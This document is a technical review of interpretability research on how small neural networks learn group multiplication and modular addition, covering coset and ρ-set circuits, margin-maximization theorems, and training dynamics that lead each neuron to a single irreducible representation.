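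*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that very wide ReLU networks can also add correctly when their weights are square waves, which jump between two values, instead of smooth waves. A square wave is constant on each half of the circle, so approximate cosets describe it better than they describe a cosine.

### The geometry of hundreds of networks

Several of the same researchers later compared the hidden layers directly. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks for each of four architectures, all modulo 59. Two architectures were the transformers with fixed and learned attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings of x and y, and the other concatenated them.

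For each input pair, they treated the pre-activations of all neurons sharing a frequency as the coordinates of a point. If every neuron has equal phases for x and y, the points lie in a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions, with one circle for each input. The disc is a projection of the torus.

The network with embeddings placed side by side formed a torus, and the other three architectures mostly formed discs. Even Model B, the original example of the clock algorithm, formed a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions at the frequency examined. Its first-layer neurons therefore mostly add points, as in the pizza algorithm.

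Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice", which goes further than their evidence. Their theorem rules out the clock by assuming that every pre-activation is a wave in x plus a wave in y, and no such sum can equal a wave in x + y. But they report in their appendix that some neurons in the networks with learned attention contain a wave in x + y, so attention performs some of the multiplication. The two transformers had very similar phases, but the difference was statistically significant. The difference was much larger on the gradient measure, although that measure couldn't classify every network correctly.

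### Is it all one algorithm?

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes what the circuits have in common. Neurons form groups by frequency, each group gives higher scores to candidates near x + y on its own circle, and adding the groups' scores identifies the answer.

The abstraction leaves out how the neurons in a group work together, and this has measurable effects. If only one circle remains, a pizza circuit fails on inputs that are nearly opposite each other, while a clock circuit's accuracy doesn't depend on x − y. Predicting a damaged network's mistakes therefore requires knowing which circuit it has. "One algorithm" is a fair description of both circuits at the level of frequencies, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish them.

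The comparison with remainders is also looser than the name suggests. A remainder modulo 7 is not enough to determine a number modulo 91, but when n is prime, a single frequency is enough to determine the answer. Additional frequencies only make the correct answer's margin over the others larger and more reliable.

The ρ-set account of Wu and colleagues covers the same neurons without loosening the definition of a coset. For addition modulo a prime n, the smallest ρ-set is n evenly spaced points on a circle. A neuron that compares two of these points has a wave for x, a wave for y and an output wave whose phase is the sum of the other two, like the neurons of McCracken and colleagues. A complete circuit would need n² neurons, or 3,481 for n = 59, which is more than most of these networks have. A network whose x and y phases are independent contains a scattered sample of the full set. A pizza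 contains only the neurons whose x and y phases are equal, so its output still depends on x − y, a dependence the missing neurons would have removed.

### Beyond commutative groups

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every group. Their evidence for non-commutative groups was Stander and colleagues' coset account of networks trained on permutations, which is incomplete even for S₅. McCracken and colleagues also define approximate cosets using a single step size, which only a cyclic group has. To apply the definition to S₅, one would first have to decide which permutations count as steps.

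Later papers have begun to fill the gap. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, found neurons that activate only on exact cosets, but elementary p groups are commutative. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* extends the account to dihedral groups, the symmetries of regular polygons, where networks use exact and approximate cosets and a logarithmic number of features. These groups are a mild test, since half of their elements are rotations, which form a cyclic group.

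Alternating groups are a harder case. A July 2026 abstract listed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, reports that networks trained on them learn Schreier coset graphs. The points of such a graph are the cosets of a subgroup, and its lines show how multiplying by chosen elements moves one coset to another. For alternating groups, then, the account again uses exact cosets, including those of subgroups that aren't normal. The account by He and colleagues uses irreps for both cyclic and non-commutative groups, so it needs no separate notion of closeness for groups that have no subgroups to use.

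## Why does each neuron settle on a single representation?

The coset account doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irrep. Weights that are constant on the cosets of D₁₀, the ten-element subgroup of S₅, could combine the trivial irrep, the sign irrep and both five-dimensional irreps. Yet the D₁₀ neurons that Stander and colleagues found used only one of the two five-dimensional irreps.

Getting the right answers doesn't require single irreps either. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe a network with squared activations that simply memorizes the multiplication table. It has two neurons for each pair of elements (g, h). Let p be 1 if x = g and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if y = h and 0 otherwise. The two neurons together compute

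(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq,

which is zero for every other pair, and their output weights add the result to the logit of gh. On S₅ this takes 28,800 neurons. Each list of weights has a single non-zero entry, which spreads it over all the irreps.

Training must therefore favour neurons with a single irrep. Morwani and colleagues look for the reason in the solutions, by working out which network separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin for a given size of weights.

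### The largest margin

A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer's logit has over the highest wrong one anywhere in the multiplication table. The networks in the theorem have one hidden layer, squared activations and no biases, so doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by eight. To compare margins fairly, Morwani and colleagues fix the size of the weights using the norm

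‖θ‖ = (Σ ‖neuron‖³)^(1/3), summed over the neurons,

where ‖neuron‖ is the square root of the sum of a neuron's squared weights. Under this norm, one large neuron costs as much as several small ones that produce the same output. Ordinary weight decay has the same property in ReLU networks, where doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its squared weights by four.

An earlier theorem applies when training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on the norm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the best network, rescaled to norm 1, approaches the largest margin possible.

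For groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices, Morwani and colleagues prove that any network with the largest margin has two properties:

- The input and output weights of each neuron belong to a single non-trivial irrep.
- Every non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron.

The theorem requires at least 2Σd³ neurons, where the sum runs over the dimensions d of the non-trivial irreps. For S₅ this is 1,190. It also requires the sum of d^(3/2) χ(g) over the non-trivial irreps to be negative for every element g except the identity. S₃, S₄ and S₅ meet this condition, but S₆ and A₅ don't, as their character tables show. Morwani and colleagues also give a more general version, in which each neuron still uses one irrep but the best network may contain only some of the irreps.

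They prove a similar result for addition modulo a prime p, with frequencies in place of irreps. In that case, 4(p − 1) neurons are enough, and the phase of each neuron's output wave is the sum of its two input phases.

### Why mixing irreps is wasteful

When the activation squares the sum of w_l(x) and w_r(y), only the product term can raise the right answer above the others on average. How much this term adds to the right answer depends on the average of w_l(x)·w_r(y)·w_u(xy) over all input pairs.

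This average splits neatly into irreps. As before, let A, B and C be the matrices that give a neuron's left, right and output weights in an irrep, so that its part of w_l(x) is tr(ρ(x)A), and so on. With real orthogonal matrices,

average of w_l(x)·w_r(y)·w_u(xy) = Σ tr(CᵀBA)/d², summed over the irreps.

No term combines two different irreps, because their matrix entries are orthogonal. For example, a left weight in the standard irrep and a right weight in the sign irrep contribute nothing together.

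Suppose each of the three lists is scaled so that its squared entries average 1. If an irrep holds a share ε of each list's squared size, its term in the sum is at most ε^(3/2)/√d. The exponent is greater than 1, so dividing a neuron between irreps reduces its effect. A neuron that splits each list's squared size equally between two irreps of the same dimension achieves at most 2 × (1/2)^(3/2) = 0.71 of what it could with one. An equal split among three such irreps achieves at most 0.58. Including the trivial irrep is worse still, because a constant part takes up some of the squared size without giving the right answer any average lead.

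The bound also depends on the dimension. If a proof compared the right answer with the plain average of the wrong ones, the best neurons would all use the sign irrep, which can't tell permutations of the same sign apart. Morwani and colleagues therefore weight the wrong answers so that a neuron can do equally well with any non-trivial irrep. On S₅, about 77% of the weight falls on wrong answers with the right sign, although these are only half of the wrong answers. The condition on characters ensures that no weight is negative.

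The last step is to combine the neurons. If each non-trivial character enters the logits in proportion to its dimension, then on S₅ the right answer gets a logit of 119 and every wrong answer gets −1, up to a common factor. Because the wrong answers tie, their weighted average equals the highest of them, and the network reaches the largest possible margin. The proof shows that every network with this margin must have such a tie. The resulting logits contain all the non-trivial irreps, and each neuron can supply only one, so the network needs at least one neuron for each irrep.

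### How close do trained networks come?

Morwani and colleagues trained squared-activation networks on S₃, S₄ and S₅ with a small penalty on their norm. The S₅ network had 2,000 neurons. In all three cases the margin approached the predicted maximum, and by the end of training each neuron was concentrated in a single irrep. Getting this result required repeatedly doubling the learning rate, from 0.05 to 12.8 on S₅, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

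In the ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues, each neuron also settles on one irrep, but the networks with one hidden layer used only two to four of the six non-trivial irreps of S₅. These networks had 128 neurons, far fewer than the 1,190 in the theorem, and trained on part of the table. The ReLU probably isn't why they used so few irreps, because Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 neurons and ordinary weight decay to add modulo 71, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies.

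Its neurons were slightly less pure than the theory predicts for squared activations. A typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency, compared with almost 100% in the squared-activation network. The weak second wave that Yip and colleagues found at double the main frequency may explain some of the difference.

The margin argument identifies the best solution but doesn't show that training finds it. The theorem about small penalties applies to the network with the lowest loss overall, and gradient descent could stop at a different one.

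### Following one neuron through training

He and colleagues analyze gradient descent from random initial weights. In their networks with squared activations, each neuron has three weight lists of fixed length and a separate number that sets its scale. This scale starts small and stays fixed while the directions of the lists change. During this stage, the logits are therefore close to zero, and the network gives all candidates nearly the same probability. The loss is then approximately a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron, so each neuron learns independently of the others.

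To see where a neuron ends up, He and colleagues apply the group Fourier transform to its weights. In these terms, gradient descent always moves the neuron in the direction that most increases a single quantity, which they call its energy. For real matrices it is

Ω = Σ tr(CᵀBA)/d², summed over the non-trivial irreps.

This is the same average of w_l(x)·w_r(y)·w_u(xy) as in the margin proof, but without the trivial part.

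The energy has a peak for each non-trivial irrep. In the scaling used above, the peak's height is 1/√d, where d is the irrep's dimension. On S₅, the height is 1 for the sign irrep, 0.5 for the four-dimensional irreps, 0.45 for the five-dimensional ones and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. A neuron that can only move uphill ends on the peak its starting weights lead to, which may not be the highest. This is why the neurons don't all settle on the sign irrep.

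The theorem is that a randomly initialized neuron converges to one non-trivial irrep with probability 1. If the irrep's matrices are complex, the neuron also keeps the conjugate irrep, because its weights are real. The proof classifies all the points where the neuron could stop moving. Some have negative energy, or have zero energy and only a constant part left. A neuron can reach these only if its three lists start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep. At other stopping points, several irreps are in balance, or the matrices in one irrep have more than one direction. An arbitrarily small change in the right direction then lets the energy rise again. Random starting weights have zero probability of leading to either kind of point, so the neuron ends at a peak of the energy.

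The trivial irrep has no term in the energy. Nothing replenishes a list's constant part as the others grow, so it fades away.

### Three frequencies in one neuron

Addition modulo 7 shows how one irrep comes to dominate a neuron. It has three non-trivial real irreps, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and a random list of weights contains a wave of each frequency. Suppose that the two inputs share one list, that the input and output lists start with equal amounts of each frequency, and that the phases already match. Under the equations of He and colleagues, each wave's magnitude then grows at a rate proportional to its square, while a common rescaling keeps the total length fixed.

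If the magnitudes start in the ratio 6 : 5 : 4, the shares of the neuron's squared weights develop as follows.

| Moment | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Early | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Later | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Late | 97% | 3% | 1% |

A wave twice as large as another grows four times as fast, so even a small initial lead is decisive. He and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the wave that starts largest always comes to dominate, and that its lead grows exponentially.

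Real starting weights also have mismatched phases. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked every frequency in a neuron trained to add modulo 23. With one list for both inputs, the phases match when the output phase is twice the input phase. The cosine of the mismatch controls how fast a wave grows, so a wave 60° out initially grows half as fast as a matched wave of the same size, and one more than 90° out shrinks at first. Training also reduces the mismatch, and waves that start closer to a match generally align sooner. The winning frequency typically began with a fairly large magnitude and a small mismatch. He, Wang and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the outcome.

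### Why the matrices have rank one

For irreps above one dimension, the theorem of He and colleagues also covers what happens inside the winning irrep. The matrices A, B and C all end with rank one, and they align across the layers:

C ∝ BA, A ∝ BᵀC, B ∝ CAᵀ,

where every constant of proportionality is positive. For one-dimensional irreps the matrices are single numbers, and the relations only require the two input phases to add up to the output phase.

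Spreading a matrix over several directions is wasteful for the same reason as mixing irreps. Take three 4 × 4 matrices, each with squared entries that sum to 1. If all three are half the identity matrix, tr(CᵀBA) is 0.5. If they have rank one and their directions align, the trace is 1, the largest possible value.

He and colleagues describe this structure as a new finding, but Wu and colleagues had already found rank-one matrices with C ∝ BA in ReLU networks trained on S₅. The inequalities in the margin proof also become equalities in the rank-one case. He and colleagues tested their prediction on a group of 21 elements with three-dimensional irreps. The matrices' second-largest singular value fell towards zero relative to the largest, as expected if they approach rank one.

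The theory can't produce the shared vector and small vector sets of the ρ-set account, because each neuron moves independently of the rest. When the irreps are real, it even implies that the final vectors are spread evenly over all directions, since rotating a neuron's vectors changes neither its energy nor the probability of its starting weights. For real matrices, this symmetry appears to answer the question He and colleagues leave open about how the vectors are distributed.

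Squared activations need an even spread to multiply matrices, so in this idealized setting a very wide network would give exactly the scores that the GCR algorithm predicts. The small vector sets in the ReLU networks must come from something the theory omits, such as the ReLU, the limited width, or the way neurons affect one another once the logits are no longer small.

### Even spread and majority vote in commutative groups

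He et al. give a much more detailed account for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. In these groups, only the trivial irrep is its own conjugate, and in their setup both inputs share one list of weights. The random initial weights contain every non-trivial irrep in the same way, so each neuron is equally likely to end with any of them. The neuron's phase is uniformly distributed around the circle and independent of the irrep.

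In a group of even order, a few irreps are their own conjugates, and the uniformity theorem doesn't apply. He et al. trained a network on a commutative group of 30 elements with one such irrep. Most neurons behaved as before, but those that settled on the self-conjugate irrep had only a plus or minus sign instead of a phase.

No single neuron gives reliable answers. Its output contains a wave that peaks at the right answer, but also unwanted waves that depend on its phase. The researchers compare the whole network to a majority vote, in which the unwanted waves cancel because the phases are evenly spread. What remains, apart from a constant, is

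2 for z = x + y, plus 1 for z = 2x, plus 1 for z = 2y.

For example, if the inputs are 1 and 3 modulo 7, the right answer, 4, scores 2. The candidates 2 and 6 each score 1, and the others score 0.

The two false peaks are the weakness of the pizza circuit in another form. With squared activations, the pizza formula for one frequency is

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − z)),

which equals

½ cos(ω(x + y − z)) + ¼ cos(ω(2x − z)) + ¼ cos(ω(2y − z)).

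Adding all the frequencies turns each cosine into a peak at one candidate, with heights in the ratio 2:1:1. The false peaks arise because both inputs share a list and so share a phase. Independent phases would remove them, as they remove the pizza factor in ReLU networks.

In the second stage of training, the directions stay fixed and only the scales change. If the right answer already has the highest score for every pair, a common scale grows at least logarithmically with time and the loss falls to zero. He and colleagues prove that this condition holds for commutative groups of odd order, but they rely on experiments for non-commutative groups.

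### From the theory to the original networks

Unlike this theory, the original experiments use ReLU networks, train all the weights together and use only part of the multiplication table for training. The convergence theorem also describes the simplified loss after unlimited training time, whereas the real loss has been shown to lead to nearly the same weights only for a limited time. That time is longer when the initial weights are smaller.

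The ReLU seems to be the least serious difference. In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all sums modulo 23 and then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential function. It fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with u and u³, where u is the pre-activation. The network therefore needs only the part of the activation that is the same for u and −u, and the square has such a part too. This shows that the trained weights work with squared activations, but not that ReLU neurons learn those weights in the same way as neurons trained with squared activations.

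Training on part of the table matters more, because the separation between irreps depends on averaging over every pair of inputs. When some pairs are missing, the sums no longer cancel exactly, and the parts of a neuron in different irreps affect one another.

The same modular-addition paper includes an experiment of this kind, training on 75% of the sums modulo 23 with strong weight decay. At first, all the frequencies in a neuron grew at different rates, and the network used the resulting mixture to memorize the training pairs. The only test pairs it got right were reversed training pairs, such as 5 + 3 when 3 + 5 was in the training set. Then the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force.

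Weight decay thus helps produce single-frequency neurons when the table is incomplete. Strong decay doesn't seem to be essential, though, since Wu and colleagues trained on 40% of the S₅ table with much weaker decay and still found one irrep per neuron.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) replace the cross-entropy loss with the squared error, start from weights close to zero, and let the network compose more than two elements. In their theory, neurons stay almost inactive until their weights line up with the part of the task that the network hasn't yet learned. They prove that the best alignment lies within a single irrep and its conjugate. For two one-hot inputs, the alignment favours irreps by the same factor as the energy of He and colleagues (1/√d for real irreps). However, they assume that a neuron keeps its irrep while it grows, and the convergence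 theorem of He and colleagues doesn't need this assumption.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) addresses incomplete data. It analyses which features emerge in group arithmetic tasks and derives a scaling law for how many training samples a network needs to generalize instead of memorizing. He and colleagues still list a rigorous treatment of splitting pairs into training and test sets as an open problem for their own approach.

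## Why are some representations learned more often than others?

In 50 runs on S₅, networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned standard-sign and the two five-dimensional irreps less often, at about equal rates, and never learned the six-dimensional one.

The theory for squared activations doesn't predict this pattern. In the analysis by He and colleagues, a neuron trained on S₅ should be equally likely to learn either of two irreps with the same dimension, such as standard and standard-sign. The bias towards standard must come from something the theory leaves out, such as the ReLU, the small hidden layer or the missing part of the multiplication table.

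### Dimension

Chughtai and colleagues first guessed that networks would prefer simple irreps, measured by the number of independent matrix entries, d². This correctly predicts that networks learn the sign irrep, with one entry, most often and the six-dimensional irrep, with 36, least often. But it can't explain why networks prefer standard to standard-sign, since both have 16 entries. It also wrongly predicts that networks learn standard-sign more often than the five-dimensional irreps, which have 25. Chughtai and colleagues still saw a rough trend and suggested that a better measure of complexity might exist.

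### Weight norm

Chughtai and colleagues report that the standard-sign irrep outperforms the standard irrep when the weight norm is fixed. This makes the preference for standard more puzzling, because weight decay penalizes large weights and so might lead networks to favour the irreps that perform best for a given norm.

The characters show why standard-sign has this advantage. For each irrep, the table gives the right answer's score, the highest score of any wrong answer, and the difference between them.

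| Irrep of S₅ | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead | Lead ÷ d^(3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.250 |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Either five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.358 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.340 |

The last column compares the leads at equal weight norm in an idealized network with squared activations, where the average lead that a fixed weight norm can produce is proportional to 1/√d. One copy of the character gives an average lead of about d, so the same weight norm produces a number of copies proportional to 1/d^(3/2). If weight norm alone determined how often networks learn each irrep, they would learn standard least often of the five faithful irreps.

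Standard does badly because of the ten candidates one swap away from the right answer, but a sign circuit lowers their scores. Adding half a copy of the sign character takes little extra weight and raises standard's lead from 2 to 3, which brings the figure in the last column to 0.353. Standard-sign gains nothing from the same addition, because its closest rivals include even permutations. Most networks learn the sign early, so standard's disadvantage is small in practice. But this only brings standard almost level with standard-sign and doesn't explain why networks learn it more often.

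### The smallest ρ-set

Wu and colleagues propose a different measure, the number of vectors in an irrep's smallest ρ-set. The number of neurons in a complete circuit is the square of this count.

| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Stabilizer | Neurons in a complete circuit | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | S₅ | – | not counted |
| Sign | 1 | 2 | A₅ | 4 (2 are enough) | most often |
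| Standard | 4 | 5 | S₄ | 25 | most often |
| 5d-0 | 5 | 6 | F₂₀ | 36 | less often |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 10 | A₄ | 100 | less often |
| 5d-1 | 5 | 10 (printed as 12) | 12 elements | 100 | less often |
| 6d | 6 | 20 | 6 elements | 400 | never |

The paper's count of 12 vectors for 5d-1 must be a mistake. The stabilizer has 12 elements, so there are 120/12 = 10 vectors, which matches the paper's longer list of subgroups. Each vector corresponds to one of the ten unordered pairs of items.

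The standard-sign irrep needs twice as many vectors as the standard irrep because it also negates vectors under odd permutations. Swapping 1 and 2 sends b₁ to b₂ under the standard irrep but to −b₂ under standard-sign, so the standard-sign set has to contain the five vectors and their negatives.

The difference in neurons may be smaller than 25 against 100. Suppose a standard-sign circuit keeps only the 50 neurons whose first vector is one of the original five, while the second can be any of the ten. The logits are then exactly half as large, because the leftover terms cancel when the neurons are summed. With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), as in the earlier example, these 50 neurons give the right answer a lead of 2. The standard circuit gives the same lead with 25 neurons of the same size. In this example, standard needs half as much weight as standard-sign, which reverses the result from the characters.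 Other choices of a can narrow the difference.

### How good is the match?

Wu and colleagues state that ordering the irreps by smallest ρ-set gives the same order as the 50 runs, but the match is only rough. Smallest ρ-set and dimension both correctly put sign and standard first and 6d last. Smallest ρ-set does clearly better than dimension only in separating standard from standard-sign.

The explanation fits the middle of the table less well. The circuit for 5d-0 needs 36 neurons, much closer to the 25 for standard than to the 100 for standard-sign. 5d-0 should therefore be clearly more common than both the other five-dimensional irrep and standard-sign, but Chughtai and colleagues describe all three as about equally common.

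The size of the smallest ρ-set does not predict which irreps networks learn most often on A₅. The smallest ρ-sets have 5 vectors for the standard irrep, 6 for the five-dimensional irrep and 12 for each three-dimensional irrep (the corners of an icosahedron), so by this measure the three-dimensional irreps should be the rarest. But the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on A₅ learned lower-dimensional irreps more often, as dimension predicts. Of the eight networks, seven learned 3d-a, six learned 3d-b, five learned the four-dimensional standard irrep and three learned the five-dimensional irrep.

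The results for S₆ are also hard to explain by ρ-set size. One of its nine-dimensional irreps has a ρ-set of only 10 vectors, one for each way of splitting six items into two groups of three, while standard-sign needs 12. Yet three of the four one-hidden-layer networks learned standard-sign, and none of the eight networks learned a nine-dimensional irrep.

Eight networks per group are too few to measure frequencies precisely, but enough to cast doubt on ρ-set size as a general rule. Although ρ-set size explains one important comparison on S₅ that dimension can't, dimension does better on the other two groups.

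### Does the hidden layer run out of room?

Some representations may be learned more often because their circuits need fewer neurons. A hidden layer of 128 neurons has room for complete circuits for sign and standard, which together need fewer than 30. A complete standard-sign circuit would take up most of the layer, and a complete circuit for 6d wouldn't fit.

Chughtai and colleagues varied the layer's width from 32 to 256 neurons and found no noticeable effect on the preference. If lack of room caused the preference, widening the layer should have visibly weakened it, because 32 neurons have room for complete sign and standard circuits and almost nothing else. The evidence is thin, though, because they give no counts and the smaller networks often failed to generalize. Lack of room does seem to matter in the smallest networks, since some of them learned a higher-dimensional irrep instead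 of the sign.

The lists of learned irreps can also include irreps without complete circuits, because the threshold for a key representation is low. For example, one S₅ network with 128 neurons learned sign, standard, standard-sign and 5d-a. By Wu and colleagues' count, complete circuits for all four would need at least 163 neurons, so at least one was probably incomplete.

Of the four S₅ transformers, which had 512 hidden neurons each, two learned standard and two learned standard-sign. The preference for standard may therefore be weaker in wider networks, though four runs are too few to establish this. None of the four learned both, even though the layer had room for both circuits, so networks evidently don't keep adding irreps until the layer is full.

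The size of the set could still matter earlier in training. If 40 neurons settled on each of the two four-dimensional irreps and took up pairs of vectors at random, they would cover about 80% of the 25 pairs for standard but only 33% of the 100 pairs for standard-sign. The standard circuit would then work better at first, and weight decay could remove the standard-sign circuit. Training the same S₅ network at widths from 128 to several thousand and counting the irreps at each width would test this conjecture.

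### Learning one irrep at a time

Marchetti and colleagues derive the order in which networks learn irreps. Their networks compose k group elements (k = 2 in the usual task) and use a polynomial of degree k as the activation.

Each group element is represented by a different rearrangement of one chosen list of |G| numbers, the encoding vector. One-hot inputs are the special case where the list has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network must output the encoding of the product of the input elements.

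Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Most neurons are dormant, with weights near zero. Each slowly turns towards the direction that correlates best with the error that remains, which lies within one irrep that the network has not yet learned.
2. The neurons that have found the best irrep grow quickly and together fit its part of the task. That part disappears from the error, and the remaining dormant neurons turn towards the next irrep.

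The loss therefore falls in stages, with a plateau before the network learns each new irrep. The assumption that neurons keep their irrep while they grow held approximately in experiments, and it held more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

The next irrep is the unlearned one with the highest score,

score(ρ) = s^(k+1) / (C·d)^((k−1)/2).

Here d is the dimension of the irrep ρ, and C is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 otherwise. The number s is the largest singular value of the encoding vector's Fourier matrix at ρ, which measures how strongly the vector contains the irrep. The power is k + 1 because the encoding enters once for each input and once for the output.

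For two elements of S₃, the score is s³ for the sign and s³/√2 for the two-dimensional irrep. The table applies the rule to three encoding vectors, each with entries that sum to zero, as the theory requires.

| Entry at e | Each rotation | Each flip | s, sign | s, two-dimensional | Score, sign | Score, two-dimensional | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | sign |
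| 0.9 | −0.2 | −1/6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.94 | sign |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.66 | two-dimensional |

The first row is a one-hot vector with its average subtracted. It contains both irreps equally strongly, so the sign comes first because it has the lower dimension. In the second row the two-dimensional irrep is slightly stronger, but the sign still comes first, because the two-dimensional irrep's s would have to be at least 12% larger than the sign's. A suitable encoding can therefore put either irrep first, and an encoding with s = 0 for an irrep removes it from the task.

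Longer sequences strengthen the preference for low-dimensional irreps. With one-hot inputs, lengthening the sequence to five elements lowers the two-dimensional irrep's score from 0.71 to 0.25, while the sign's stays at 1. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on this group with two to five elements, and the delay between the sign and the two-dimensional irrep grew with the length. They also changed the size of the starting weights with each length, so length alone may not explain the growth. In their other experiments, they often chose encodings in which low-dimensional irreps were stronger because this produced cleaner stages, so those runs are a weaker test of the effect of dimension itself.

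### Does the order explain the frequencies?

If networks learn irreps in a certain order but stop before learning all of them, the earlier irreps would appear in more finished networks. With one-hot inputs on S₅, the scores equal the heights of the energy peaks, which fall from 1 for the sign irrep to 0.5 for the four-dimensional irreps and 0.41 for the six-dimensional irrep.

This agrees with the finding that networks learn the sign representation first and never learn the 6d one. Marchetti and colleagues also say that their theory establishes a form of strong universality, in which networks learn irreps from lower to higher dimension. They argue that Chughtai and colleagues had difficulty seeing this order because the effect is subtle when the network composes only two elements.

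Irreps with more than one dimension have similar scores, so small random differences could reverse their order. That may be why some A₅ networks learned a four- or five-dimensional irrep before the three-dimensional ones. But the standard and standard-sign irreps have identical scores, and the theory assumes no ties. With one-hot inputs, the rule depends only on dimension, so it can't distinguish these two irreps either.

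The theory also describes much larger networks. For products of two elements, it guarantees that 12d³ neurons are enough to fit a real irrep of dimension d exactly. That is 768 neurons for the standard irrep of S₅ and 7,140 for all six non-trivial irreps. A network that fully minimizes the squared error has to learn every irrep in the encoding. The rule doesn't explain why a ReLU network with 128 neurons learns only two irreps.

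### What the set-up can change

The group determines which irreps exist, along with their dimensions, characters and smallest ρ-sets. These are the same in every run, so they can make networks learn one irrep more often than another, but they can't explain why two runs learn different irreps.

The input encoding can considerably change the order in which networks learn representations. But it probably did not cause the preference for the standard representation, because the original networks received one-hot inputs, which contain every irrep equally strongly.

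Architecture matters more, since transformers learn fewer irreps. The learning rule can matter too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) compares networks trained to add modulo 31 under a standard learning rule with networks trained under one that equalizes credit. It ranks each network's frequencies by their power in the first layer, then measures accuracy after keeping or removing the leading ones. Both kinds of network depend on their leading frequencies, but the equalized networks spread this dependence over more of them.

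The starting weights account for much of the remaining variation. Wu and colleagues used the same training pairs for all 100 of their S₅ networks, so the choice of data can't explain why about half of the networks fitted the ρ-set account and half didn't.

### Can the starting weights predict the result?

Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the initial weights might contain "lottery tickets", early advantages that would let one predict before training which features a network will learn. For single neurons in modular addition, He and colleagues have largely confirmed this, since a neuron's initial magnitudes and phases predict its likely frequency.

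This doesn't yet show that a whole run can be predicted. The main network has 512 neurons and only 11 available frequencies, and it learns all 11. What each neuron learns depends on its starting weights, but the network as a whole would end up with the same frequencies in almost any run.

The list of irreps that networks learn on S₅ varies, and no one appears to have predicted it from the initial weights. The general theorem of He and colleagues guarantees that each neuron ends on one irrep but doesn't specify which. Because neurons move independently in that theory, one could predict each neuron's irrep by running the simplified equations from its actual starting weights. This prediction would not cover the later stages of training, when a small network can drop an irrep it has already learned.

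Choosing the irrep with the largest share of a neuron's starting weights would poorly predict which irreps networks learn. Random weights lie mostly in the larger irreps, so this rule would usually predict the six-dimensional irrep, which none of the 50 networks learned, and almost never the sign irrep, which was one of the two they learned most often.
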